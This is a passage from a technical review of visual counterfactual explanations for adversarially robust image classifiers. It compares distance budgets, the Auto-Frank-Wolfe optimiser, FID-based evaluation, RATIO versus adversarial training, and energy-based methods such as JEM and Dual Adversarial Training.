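The target can be any class, including the one the network already predicts. Augustin and colleagues targeted both the correct class and the predicted one for CIFAR-10 images that all their networks misclassified. For one photograph of a dog, they increased the confidence in "dog" to see which features had been missing, and the confidence in the wrong answer to see which features had supported it. They also displayed 48 of the 70 misclassified images, picked at random to avoid showing only flattering examples.

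Misclassified images can be misleading if the label is wrong. Among the 199 house-number images that every network misclassified, the label was often incorrect or referred to a digit at the edge of the picture. In these cases, a counterfactual for the labeled class adds features of a digit that the classifier shouldn't be expected to report.

Most pairs of ImageNet classes are so different that changing one into the other would require altering most of the image. Boreiko and colleagues therefore chose targets with WordNet, a lexical database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. From the root, they moved down each branch until they reached a node with 3 to 10 ImageNet classes below it, and treated those classes as a cluster. One cluster, "geological formation", includes coral reef, cliff, valley and volcano. They then picked a random image from each cluster and produced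 a counterfactual for every class in that cluster. For randomly selected CIFAR-10 images, they used the network's second most likely class as the target. Even dissimilar pairs such as deer and bird often worked on CIFAR-10, because its images are small.

A counterfactual budget, unlike the training radius, has to be large enough to change an image's true class. Augustin and colleagues showed CIFAR-10 counterfactuals at l2 budgets from 0.5 to 3, the largest of which is twelve times the inlier radius of RATIO-0.25. No single budget suits every image, because some need only a new texture while others need a new colour or shape.

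A distance budget can rule out the color changes that a counterfactual needs. Boreiko and colleagues tried to turn a soccer ball into a tennis ball with an l1.5 budget of 100, twice their usual budget for ImageNet, but the ball did not turn yellow. Turning it yellow requires removing most of the blue from its white pixels and adding a lot of red and green to its black ones. Since $100^{1.5} = 1{,}000$, the budget is enough to move only 1,000 of the image's 150,528 values from one extreme to the other. The confidence stayed below 80%, whereas successful counterfactuals typically reach 97% or more after calibration.

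A series of budgets is more informative than a single image. In a workshop version of the paper, Boreiko and colleagues give an example that starts from a photograph of a coral reef, which the network took for a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, with a confidence of 0.12. Its confidence in two targets rose with the l1.5 budget:

| Target | Budget 50 | Budget 75 | Budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
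| Volcano | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The series shows that reaching the volcano target takes less change, although the two targets look almost equally easy to reach when viewed only at a budget of 100. Viewers can also compare when features become visible with when the confidence rises. If the confidence is high while the picture still looks unchanged, the image is closer to an adversarial example than to an explanation.

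A series of images made with increasing budgets can also reveal failed searches. Every image allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the highest achievable confidence cannot fall as the budget grows. If the reported confidence falls, the search at the larger budget missed a better image. Boreiko and colleagues recommend showing users counterfactuals in an interactive display that lets them vary the budget.

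### How the distance shapes the change

Augustin and colleagues used an l2 budget, which seems to suit robust networks trained with l2 perturbations, but on ImageNet l2 counterfactuals tend to change the whole picture, including background unrelated to the object. In one example from Boreiko and colleagues, a cougar became a cheetah with a confidence of 0.99 under both an l2 and an l1.5 budget. Maps of the changes show that the l1.5 version altered mainly the animal, while the l2 version altered much of the scene.

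The reason is visible in a single step on an image with four pixel values. Suppose the gradient is (4, 2, 1, 1), so that a small change to the first value raises the objective four times as much as the same change to the third. Ignoring pixel limits, the best change of a given $l_p$ size makes each value's change proportional to its gradient raised to the power $1/(p-1)$. The total change then divides as follows, in per cent:

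| Distance | Power of the gradient | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| l2 | 1 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| l1.5 | 2 | 73 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| l1 | no limit | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under l2, doubling the change to one value quadruples its contribution to the sum that the budget limits, so it is better to spread the change across many values. Under l1, doubling the change only doubles the contribution, so it is best to put the whole change on the most effective value. Under l1.5, doubling the change multiplies the contribution by 2.8. If the gradient in the background is a tenth of the gradient on the object, a background value changes a tenth as much as an object value under l2, but only a hundredth as much under l1.5. This difference determines whether the scene visibly changes in a photograph where most values belong to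 the background.

Although l1 is the most selective, it does not give the best pictures because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The most effective value moves until it reaches its limit, then the next most effective one does the same, and so on, which leaves scattered single pixels in extreme colours. Boreiko and colleagues observed this when they raised the confidence in the correct class for a photograph of a dung beetle that the network had mistaken for a tiger beetle. They chose $p = 1.5$ as a compromise between l1 and l2 after inspecting images, so other values may work as well or better.

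The same numerical budget allows different changes to an image under each distance. The following table gives the budgets that Boreiko and colleagues used and, for ImageNet, shows two extreme ways to distribute each budget across a 224 × 224 pixel image.

| Distance | CIFAR-10 budget | ImageNet budget | ImageNet values that could go from 0 to 1 | Change per value if spread evenly, in brightness levels of 256 |
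|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 20 | 400 | 400 | 0.7 |
| l1.5 | 6 | 50 | 354 | 4.5 |
| l2 | 2.5 | 12 | 144 | 7.9 |

They set the budgets to make the average confidence high and the changes visible. On ImageNet, the l1.5 counterfactuals had an average l2 size of 11.0, close to the l2 budget of 12, so a much tighter limit on the size of the changes does not explain why the l1.5 images look more restrained.

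### Auto-Frank-Wolfe

Projected gradient descent needs a fast way to project an image back into the permitted region. A simple formula does this for l2 and l-infinity, and an efficient algorithm exists for l1, but neither was available for l1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe method, whose steps stay inside the region and so need no projection.

At each step, the method treats the objective as if it were a straight slope with the gradient at the current image $x^k$. It finds the image $s^k$ in the whole permitted region that would be best on that slope, and then moves part of the way towards it:

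$$s^k = \underset{s\in[0,1]^d,\;\|s-x\|_p\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \langle s, \nabla \log \hat p_t(x^k)\rangle, \qquad x^{k+1} = (1-\gamma^k)\,x^k + \gamma^k s^k$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The permitted region is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With $\gamma^k$ between 0 and 1, the new image lies on such a line and therefore satisfies both the budget and the pixel limits.

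Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks found $s^k$ for the distance limit alone and then clipped the pixel values. Boreiko and colleagues derived a solution that takes both limits into account. Let $w$ be the gradient and $\delta = s^k - x$ the change from the original image. Each value should move in the direction that its gradient favours, by the amount

$$|\delta_i| = \min\big(r_i,\; (c\,|w_i|)^{1/(p-1)}\big)$$

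Here $r_i$ is how far value $i$ can move in that direction before it reaches 0 or 1. The number $c$ is the same for all values, and a larger $c$ makes the changes larger. The algorithm picks the $c$ that uses up the budget exactly, unless the budget is so large that every value can go to its limit. Finding $c$ mainly requires sorting the values, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the image.

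For the earlier gradient (4, 2, 1, 1) and an l1.5 budget of about 0.705, the best changes without pixel limits are 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04. If the first value can rise by only 0.36, clipping cuts the first change to 0.36 and leaves the others alone. The total change then has an l1.5 size of only 0.44, so part of the budget goes unused. The formula also sets the first change to 0.36 but raises the others to about 0.45, 0.11 and 0.11. The gain predicted from the gradient is 2.56, compared with 1.84 for clipping. Boreiko and colleagues found that the formula had a small but consistent advantage on real images.

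The "Auto" part adjusts the step share $\gamma^k$ during the search. The paper's appendix gives it as $M/\sqrt{k+2}$, with $M$ starting at 2. As written, the formula exceeds 1 at the start and would overshoot $s^k$, so the share needs a cap of 1. At the checkpoints where Auto-PGD would halve its step size, the algorithm multiplies $M$ by 0.75 instead. Even if $M$ never shrinks, the share falls to 0.23 by $k = 75$.

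Boreiko and colleagues compared their schedule with many fixed and steadily decreasing ones, using an l1.5 budget of 50. It reached the highest log-confidence with 75 iterations and the second highest with 25 and 125. On CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget, one decreasing schedule did better, but only after tuning that would have to be repeated for every classifier and distance.

They also ran both algorithms with the same l2 budget to produce 10,000 counterfactuals. Auto-PGD reached only slightly higher confidences than Auto-Frank-Wolfe, so the visible differences between l2 and l1.5 images probably come from the choice of distance, not the optimiser.

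### Ratings and the location of changes

Boreiko and colleagues compared the three distances in a study with 18 people. They used an ImageNet network adversarially trained on l2 perturbations, then briefly trained to resist l1 and l-infinity perturbations too. For each of 94 images, participants saw an l1, an l1.5 and an l2 counterfactual. They marked which ones looked realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle yet understandable changes. They could mark several images or none.

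The final version of the paper gives lower figures for realism than an earlier version, though the order of the three distances is the same. The percentages were:

| Property | l1 | l1.5 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic (final version) | 23.5 | 38.2 | 33.8 |
| Realistic (earlier version) | 37.6 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| Meaningful (earlier version) | 62.0 | 72.5 | 73.6 |
| Subtle (earlier version) | 46.5 | 65.8 | 55.6 |

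l1.5 beats l2 most clearly on subtlety, by about ten points. It leads by only four to six points on realism, and l2 is marginally ahead on meaningful features. Even by the higher figures, participants found fewer than half of the l1.5 images realistic. The best-rated examples included a promontory turned into a volcano and a hummingbird turned into a brambling. The worst-rated included a paddle turned into a bearskin hat, where the l1 change was too localised and too intense in colour and the l2 change covered the whole image.

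To measure where the changes fall, Boreiko and colleagues used ImageNet-S, a dataset that marks which pixels of an ImageNet picture belong to the object. They took 2,048 images with a single connected object and chose the target classes with WordNet. For each counterfactual, they calculated each pixel's share of the total change by summing the absolute change over the three colours at that pixel and dividing by the total for the image. They then computed the average distance of the change from the object, the share of it inside the object, and an overlap score. For the overlap score, they took the most-changed pixels that together made up 95% of the change, and divided the area these pixels shared with the object by the area covered by either.

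With l2, the change lay on average 14.4 pixels from the object, and only 57% of it fell inside the object. The overlap scores were 0.05 for l1, 0.38 for l1.5 and 0.35 for l2. The l1 changes were well placed but covered too little of the object. In one example, which turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the average distance was 0.04 pixels for l1, 2.85 for l1.5 and 77.8 for l2, but the l1 version reached a confidence of only 0.33, compared with 0.94 for l1.5 and 0.99 for l2.

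The overlap scores for l1.5 and l2 differ only slightly, which suggests that the Samoyed is an extreme case. A counterfactual doesn't need a perfect overlap score, because the new class may need longer ears or a larger body than fits within the original outline. Average FID scores on CIFAR-10 slightly favour l2 for RATIO, so l1.5 is not the better choice for every classifier. Changes outside the object can also be informative when the classifier relies on spurious features. Both l1.5 and l2 counterfactuals revealed such features, while l1 counterfactuals did not.

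## Comparing robust classifiers by the images they produce

If the search procedure stays the same, differences between counterfactual images come from the classifier. Researchers have compared these images to learn which kinds of robustness they depend on and whether training on outliers improves them. They first compared the images by eye and later also used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score with an important weakness for counterfactuals.

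### What FID measures

To compute FID, one passes a set of real images and a set of produced images through Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, and records the features that the network computes for each image. Each set then has a mean feature vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for produced images,

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

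where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, but 0.5 and 2 in produced ones, the FID is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

FID compares whole sets of images, so it does not check whether an image meant to become a cat looks like a cat. According to *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), it is also strongly biased towards methods that barely alter the original, since an untouched photograph is perfectly realistic. A common remedy is split FID, which *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) also uses. Split FID compares counterfactuals for one half of the images with the untouched other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. This avoids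 comparing a counterfactual with its own original, but a method that changed nothing would still score well, because both halves would consist of real photographs.

Boreiko and colleagues therefore also started the search from outliers. An outlier has to change considerably before it resembles an inlier, so a method that leaves it unchanged gets a high FID. For the inlier score, they generated 10,000 counterfactuals, each targeting the class that the compared classifiers jointly ranked second. For outliers, they targeted the class the classifiers jointly predicted. The ImageNet outliers came from ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs of ImageNet classes, so not all of these images are strictly outliers.

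Their ImageNet results show why it helps to start from outliers as well as inliers. With an l1.5 budget, an ordinary network had an inlier FID of 9.4, close to the 8.4 of an adversarially trained one, even though the ordinary network's changes added no visible class features. Starting from outliers, the FID was 50.3 for the ordinary network and 24.3 for the adversarially trained one.

Standard FID takes its features from Inception-v3, a non-robust network. Zaher and colleagues point out that it can miss changes along non-robust directions, so they also report R-FID, an existing variant that uses features from a robust network. The comparisons below all use standard FID.

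### Training radius and norm

Boreiko and colleagues trained seven PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out how robust a classifier must be to produce these images. The networks differed only in the perturbations used in adversarial training. The table gives FID for counterfactuals with an l2 budget of 2.5.

| Perturbations in training | FID from inliers | FID from outliers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
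| l2, radius 0.1 | 21.3 | 47.2 | 34.3 |
| l2, radius 0.25 | 18.2 | 44.7 | 31.4 |
| l2, radius 0.5 | 16.3 | 47.1 | 31.7 |
| l2, radius 0.75 | 15.0 | 49.6 | 32.3 |
| l2, radius 1.0 | 13.7 | 50.1 | 31.9 |
| l1, radius 12 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 34.4 |
| l-infinity, radius 8/255 | 20.2 | 60.7 | 40.5 |

Boreiko and colleagues concluded from the pictures that a radius of 0.1 is too small, that 0.25 to 0.75 give similar results, and that artefacts increase again at 1.0. The average FID is also worse at 0.1, but differs little among the larger radii. A larger radius lowers the FID from inliers, while the FID from outliers is best at 0.25. Whether 0.1 is worse also depends on the distance measure, because with an l1.5 budget its average FID (31.6) is slightly better than that for 0.75 (32.2) or 1.0 (32.1).

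FID scores also don't match visual impressions for l1 training. Boreiko and colleagues thought the l1 network produced the best-looking images of the seven, but its average FID with an l2 budget is no better than that of the network with the smallest l2 radius. The two do match for l-infinity training, which gave more artefacts and clearly the worst scores.

An experiment on ImageNet gives stronger evidence that the norm matters, because it changes a single network. Boreiko and colleagues took a ResNet50 trained with an l-infinity radius of 4/255 and fine-tuned it for one epoch to resist both l1 and l-infinity perturbations. Its robust accuracy at an l2 distance of 2 rose from 18% to 45%. The average FID of its l2 counterfactuals fell from 22.0 to 15.6, the same as for a network trained on l2 perturbations from the start. Fine-tuning that l2 network on l1 perturbations alone raised its average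 FID to 19.0. Good images therefore depend on the network resisting the kind of change that the search can make, and training against several norms makes it resist several kinds of change.

In a smaller experiment, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024) trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using AT with l-infinity radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. Instead of FID, the thesis scores each counterfactual by its average distance from the 100 most similar real images of the target digit, so lower is better. When the search stopped as soon as confidence passed 0.5, the ordinary network scored 0.437 and the robust ones scored 0.411 to 0.416. When the search continued until the gradient was nearly zero or it reached 1,000 steps, the ordinary network scored 0.390, and the robust ones scored 0.262, 0.236 and 0.221 in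 order of increasing radius.

The benefit of stronger training therefore appeared mainly when the search went well past the decision boundary, as it does when it uses its whole budget to raise confidence. The result did not hold for a table of Californian house prices, where the longer search gave less plausible counterfactuals for all three robust networks than for the ordinary one. Handwritten digits are also much simpler than photographs, and the search itself favoured inputs to which the network assigned low energy, a score that is low for inputs resembling its training data.

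### Robust networks with poor images

Robust accuracy alone is a poor predictor of the images a classifier produces. Boreiko and colleagues also compared images from seven existing CIFAR-10 classifiers, again with an l2 budget of 2.5. Robust accuracy here is measured at an l2 distance of 0.5 on the first 1,000 test images.

| Network | Training | Robust accuracy (%) | FID from inliers | FID from outliers |
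|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M | Ordinary | 0.0 | 55.4 | 83.9 |
| HenC | Common image corruptions | 0.1 | 37.9 | 67.2 |
| PAT | AT with a perceptual distance | 62.4 | 18.8 | 49.0 |
| RST-s | Random noise | 71.4 | 10.3 | 50.7 |
| GU | l2 AT with extra data | 81.7 | 15.8 | 53.9 |
| GU+FT | GU, fine-tuned for several norms | 79.2 | 11.9 | 41.2 |
| RATIO | l2 AT on inliers and outliers | 79.9 | 12.2 | 26.0 |

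In the examples shown, all seven networks reached high confidence in the target class, but BiT-M and HenC did so without meaningful changes to the image. HenC withstands common image corruptions, which aren't optimised against the network, so this kind of robustness isn't enough to produce meaningful changes.

RST-s classifies 71% of images correctly under attack, yet its counterfactuals barely differ from the originals and show few features of the target class. Its inlier FID is still the lowest of all seven networks, and only its outlier score of 50.7 reflects the problem. RST-s was trained on random noise, without adversarial training, which qualifies the earlier finding that networks smoothed with noise also produce class features.

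PAT fails in a different way, producing counterfactuals with strong artefacts. Its training limited perturbations by a perceptual distance, which is meant to match how different two images look to people. Weak l2 robustness may be part of the reason for the artefacts, since PAT's robust accuracy of 62% is close to that of the PreActResNet-18 with an l2 radius of 0.1, which also seemed inadequate judging by its images.

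GU has the highest robust accuracy in the table but the worst outlier FID of the five robust networks. Fine-tuning it for several norms lowered its robust accuracy by 2.5 points but improved both FID scores. High l2 robustness alone therefore does not determine image quality. FID is also inconclusive as a ranking. Boreiko and colleagues placed GU among the three best networks by eye, but its average FID of 34.9 is worse than RST-s's 30.5.

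A November 2026 experiment with people supports the distinction between robustness and human-like classification. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. For example, one classifier might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty participants chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. Each of the four classifiers tested matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures generated to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched those individual choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

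The near-chance figure is weak evidence against the classifiers, because the two classifiers always prefer opposite labels. Exactly one of them agrees with each participant, so the average has to be about 50%. None of the four classifiers did better than the others. The result for 17 other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, is more informative. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The four main classifiers were all trained on l-infinity perturbations of 4/255, the kind that gave worse counterfactuals in Boreiko and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, so networks trained on l2 perturbations might do better.

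### RATIO and AT side by side

Augustin and colleagues compared RATIO with AT by inspecting counterfactuals on four datasets. On CIFAR-10, RATIO-0.25 and AT-0.5 performed very similarly. With either network, cats gained pointed ears, trucks gained wheels and deer gained antlers. The two networks have almost the same robust accuracy, so the outlier term added little to the images beyond what inlier robustness already provided. There were exceptions, such as one image for which only RATIO-0.25 produced a realistic horse's head at larger budgets.

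The results differed on SVHN, the house-number dataset, where RATIO-0.25 and AT-0.25 have similar robust accuracy (65% and 63%) but AT-0.25 often produced distortions instead of digits. RATIO-0.25 produced digits at least as good as those from AT-0.5, which was trained with twice the inlier radius. Augustin and colleagues took this as a sign that robustness on outliers improves the images. This comparison is better controlled than most because all the SVHN networks were ResNet18s with the same training settings.

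ACET trains on perturbed outliers but never on perturbed inliers, and its results show that this can be enough to produce aligned gradients on inliers. On SVHN its robust accuracy was only 29%, less than half that of AT-0.25, yet its images were better than AT-0.25's. On CIFAR-10 it also produced recognisable class features, though of somewhat lower quality than those from RATIO-0.25 and AT-0.5, possibly in part because its network was smaller.

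On CIFAR-100, RATIO's images often had fewer distortions than AT's, although all the networks did worse than on CIFAR-10. Augustin and colleagues attribute the worse results to CIFAR-100 having a tenth as many training images per class and including similar classes, such as oak and maple. On Restricted ImageNet, the networks' images were about equal in quality on average.

The outlier term made a clear visual difference on SVHN and a modest one on another dataset, but the people who judged the pictures had developed the method and knew which network had made each one. It is also not obvious why SVHN should benefit most, since the outlier term barely raised robust accuracy there.

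### Confidence around outliers

Confidence measurements make a much stronger case for the outlier term. Augustin and colleagues took outliers from datasets that the networks had not trained on and searched within an l2 distance of 1.0 (7.0 on Restricted ImageNet) of each one for the image with the highest confidence in any class. The worst-case AUC measures how well confidence separates inliers from these altered outliers, with 50% being no better than chance. The table gives averages over the outlier sets in per cent. "Small" and "large" refer to the two inlier radii used on each dataset.

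| Dataset | AT, small | AT, large | RATIO, small | RATIO, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.0 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| SVHN | 48.3 | 51.1 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8 | 29.9 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.9 | 38.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the usual comparison is between RATIO-0.25, with a worst-case AUC of 84.3%, and AT-0.5, the better of the two AT networks, with 57.4%. At the same inlier radius of 0.25, the outlier term doubles the worst-case AUC. On unaltered outliers, RATIO-0.25 scores only slightly higher than AT-0.25, with 95.0% against 92.7%. ACET reaches a worst-case AUC of 81.9%, so most of the improvement comes from the outlier term, and AT on inliers adds a little more.

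Two of the six outlier sets for CIFAR-10 consist of noise, which is easier to reject than photographs. Without them, the averages fall to 79% for RATIO-0.25 and 54% for AT-0.5, but the gap remains. CIFAR-100 photographs were the hardest to reject, with 73.0% for RATIO-0.25 and 48.5% for AT-0.5.

The test favours RATIO in one respect, because it searches the same distance around outliers that RATIO used in training. Some of the high confidence that lowers the AUC may be justified, since recognisable features can begin to appear at a distance of 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The AUC figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack could find images with still higher confidence.

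Augustin and colleagues also plotted average confidence against the distance searched. Around CIFAR-10 test images, confidence in the correct class fell at a similar rate for RATIO and AT-0.5, which is consistent with their similar counterfactuals. Around outliers, the AT network's confidence rose steeply, while RATIO's stayed low out to a larger distance. These outliers were new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of RATIO's training outliers, so the curves are weaker evidence than the AUC figures.

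For someone reading a counterfactual, how quickly confidence rises matters as much as the final image. On CIFAR-10, the AT network could turn an outlier into a good image of a class at a large budget, but it became confident at much smaller budgets. RATIO's confidence usually, but not always, rose as class features appeared. The difference between image quality and confidence is clearest on Restricted ImageNet, where the networks' final images were about equally good but their worst-case AUCs were far apart.

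### Testing the FID advantage from outliers

The FID scores suggest that the outlier term improves images when the search starts from an outlier. In Boreiko and colleagues' comparison, RATIO scored 26.0 and GU scored 53.9. The difference was much smaller when the search started from inliers, where RATIO scored 12.2 and GU 15.8. GU+FT scored 11.9 there, marginally better than RATIO.

However, RATIO and GU differ in more than the outlier term. This RATIO network was a WRN-34-10. GU was a WRN-70-16, which has about twice as many layers and more channels in each, and it was trained with extra data. Both had an inlier radius of 0.5. The results from other networks make it less likely that design alone explains the gap. The seven much smaller PreActResNet-18s scored between 44.7 and 60.7 from outliers, and GU+FT scored 41.2. No robust CIFAR-10 network without outlier training came within 15 points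 of RATIO.

The choice of test outliers is a more serious concern. The outlier that Boreiko and colleagues show for CIFAR-10 comes from 80 Million Tiny Images. If the 26.0 was measured on images from that collection, RATIO was trained on the same kind of outlier, while the other networks were trained without outliers. A fairer test would compare two networks that differ only in the outlier term, using outliers from a source that neither had seen.

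RATIO's low confidence on outliers may explain part of the FID gap. When a network is already confident after a slight change to an outlier, the log-confidence can hardly rise further, so the search changes the image little after that. While confidence stays low, the search keeps changing the image until class features appear. If this explanation is right, RATIO's advantage should be largest when the search starts from outliers, and it is.

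In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) later repeated the comparison with ten small networks trained on CIFAR-10, one per class. Each learned to distinguish clean images of its class from perturbed images of the other nine. The other classes took the place of outliers, so no extra data was needed. Counterfactuals from this classifier had an FID of 37.92, compared with 43.65 for an ordinary AT network. Because they did not start from outliers, smaller changes to the images could account for some of the difference. But when Yin generated images from blurry random starting points, where leaving the image unchanged brings no benefit, the FIDs were 50.38 and 61.84, respectively.

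The two classifiers also differed in design and training radius (0.3 versus 0.5), so the perturbed outliers alone may not explain the result. Increasing the number of search steps from seven to ten raised the counterfactual FID scores to 42.33 and 50.85, a change about as large as the difference between the classifiers. Because FID depends this much on the search, scores from different papers are not comparable.

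*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (2026) combines AT with the training of an image generator. Its CIFAR-10 baselines include RATIO and standard AT, which have nearly equal accuracy (92.2% and 92.4%) and robust accuracy (76.3% and 75.7%). RATIO has the better FID, 21.96 against 28.41, but its lead is much smaller than in the 2022 comparison with GU, which matched the networks' robustness only roughly. The 2026 scores are for generated images, not for counterfactuals of particular photographs.

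## Using perturbed outliers to train a generative classifier

RATIO uses perturbed outliers only to train the classifier to have low confidence on them. A similar search for perturbations can instead turn outliers into fake inliers, which the classifier learns to distinguish from real ones. A classifier trained this way can also generate images, and its counterfactuals have scored better than RATIO's for realism.

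### Energy from the logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to all of them changes no confidence, so classification leaves their common level free. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used this freedom to express how probable the image itself is. Their Joint Energy-Based Model (JEM) defines the probability density of an image $x$ occurring with class $y$, and of the image occurring at all, as

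$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_{y} e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the usual softmax confidence. The constant $Z$ sums over every possible image, so nobody can compute it, but it is the same for all images and cancels when two are compared. The energy of an image is

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{y} e^{f_y(x)}$$

and the joint energy of an image and a class is $-f_y(x)$. Low energy means high density.

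With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the energy is −2.41. An image with logits of 7, 6 and 5 has the same confidences but an energy of −7.41, so it is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable under the model.

Ordinary training does not constrain this common level. JEM therefore adds a second term to the cross-entropy loss. Minimizing this term lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. The two effects cancel once the samples are distributed like the real images.

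### Why JEM was unstable

Drawing the samples is the difficult part. JEM uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts from noise and, at each step, moves the image towards lower energy and adds a little random noise. A correct sample requires very many steps, and each takes about as much computation as one iteration of ordinary training. Grathwohl and colleagues found that starting from fresh noise required at least 80 steps per training iteration, and even then training eventually diverged. They settled for 20 steps by storing 10,000 unfinished samples and continuing from those, which was faster but less stable.

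Occasionally a stored sample had a much higher energy than the rest. Its gradient was then orders of magnitude larger and wrecked the network. Limiting the gradients or the energies either failed to solve the problem or harmed the results, so Grathwohl and colleagues restarted failed runs from a saved copy, lowered the learning rate or took more sampling steps. The loss also depends only on the difference between the energies of real and sampled images, so the energies themselves can grow without limit.

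JEM still reached an accuracy of 92.9% on CIFAR-10, with an FID of 38.4 for generated images. It also showed some perceptual alignment without adversarial training. Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed it until the classifier's confidence in "car" exceeded 0.9. An ordinary network gave unstructured noise, an adversarially trained one gave somewhat structured but unrealistic images, and JEM gave images with visible car features.

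### From adversarial training to an energy model

AT and JEM both search for images that produce a strong output, then train the network to respond differently to them. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used this similarity to explain why robust classifiers can generate images. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (Korst and Asadulaev, 2022) added AT to a joint energy model but kept SGLD.

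*Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) replaced SGLD with an adversarial attack. The network has a single output and uses no class labels. The attack starts from outliers and follows the gradient to increase this output, while the network is trained to give the perturbed outliers a low output and real images a high one. Every attack step has the same length, so 40 steps of length 0.1 move an image a distance of at most 4. SGLD steps grow with the gradient, which can change greatly during training.

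The gradient of the new loss also nearly vanishes once the network has separated real images from fake ones. For a real image, the loss multiplies the usual energy gradient by a factor that is 0.5 at an energy of 0 but only 0.00005 at −10. A similar factor shrinks the gradient for fake images, so the energies do not diverge.

The attack adds no random noise, so it must start from varied points to find different false peaks of the output. In a two-dimensional simulation by Yin, Li and Rohde, training removed the false peaks when the attack started from points spread over the whole area. When all the starting points lay in one corner, false peaks remained elsewhere.

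### Dual Adversarial Training

Dual Adversarial Training (DAT) extends this method to a classifier. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, described it first, and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 is *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*. Each update combines three operations:

1. Apply ordinary AT to an inlier.
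2. Take an outlier, draw a class at random, and climb the gradient of that class's logit for $T$ steps. The total distance has no separate limit.
3. Train the network to tell the result, $x_T$, from an unperturbed inlier.

For the third operation, the network's estimate that an image is an inlier is $\sigma(-E(x))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The AT term is the same as in RATIO, and the methods differ in what they add to it:

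$$\text{RATIO:}\quad \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\epsilon_o} L(\mathbf{1}/K,\hat p(z))\Big]$$

$$\text{DAT:}\quad -\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ln \sigma(-E(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ln\big(1-\sigma(-E(x_T))\big)\big]$$

RATIO requires the logits on a perturbed outlier to be equal, whatever their value, while DAT requires them to be low but lets them differ. The table shows each method's loss on a perturbed outlier in a three-class problem, without the weight $\lambda$.

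| Logits | Highest confidence | Energy | RATIO loss | DAT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | −2.41 | 1.41 | 2.49 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | −1.10 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| −3, −4, −5 | 0.67 | 2.59 | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| −5, −5, −5 | 0.33 | 3.90 | 1.10 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the RATIO loss is already at its minimum, while DAT continues to push the logits down. In the third row, the DAT loss is close to its minimum, although the network still gives one class a higher probability than the others. DAT's attack can also move outliers farther. On CIFAR-10, it takes up to 40 or 50 steps of 0.1, so it can move an outlier by up to 4 or 5, while RATIO's attack stays within a radius of 1.0.

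Training starts from a classifier already trained with adversarial training (AT), then adds the outlier loss for a much shorter second stage. On CIFAR-10, the first stage takes 300 epochs and the second takes 26. Continuing AT in the second stage keeps training stable. A network whose logits change little within the training radius cannot have very large gradients there, so DAT omits the explicit gradient penalty that Yin, Li and Rohde needed. When ordinary classification training replaced AT in the second stage, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude. With AT, none of the five runs on each dataset diverged.

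Outliers are less essential to DAT than to RATIO, because they serve only as starting points. On ImageNet, 1,000 outliers gave an FID of 6.94 and 300,000 gave 6.64. On CIFAR-10, Yin, Zhang and colleagues also trained DAT from pure noise, using more and longer steps. Accuracy and robust accuracy stayed about the same, while FID worsened from 7.6 to 12.0. In their conference slides, they note that images generated from outliers keep remnants of the original background, which starting from noise avoids.

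### Learning which images are possible
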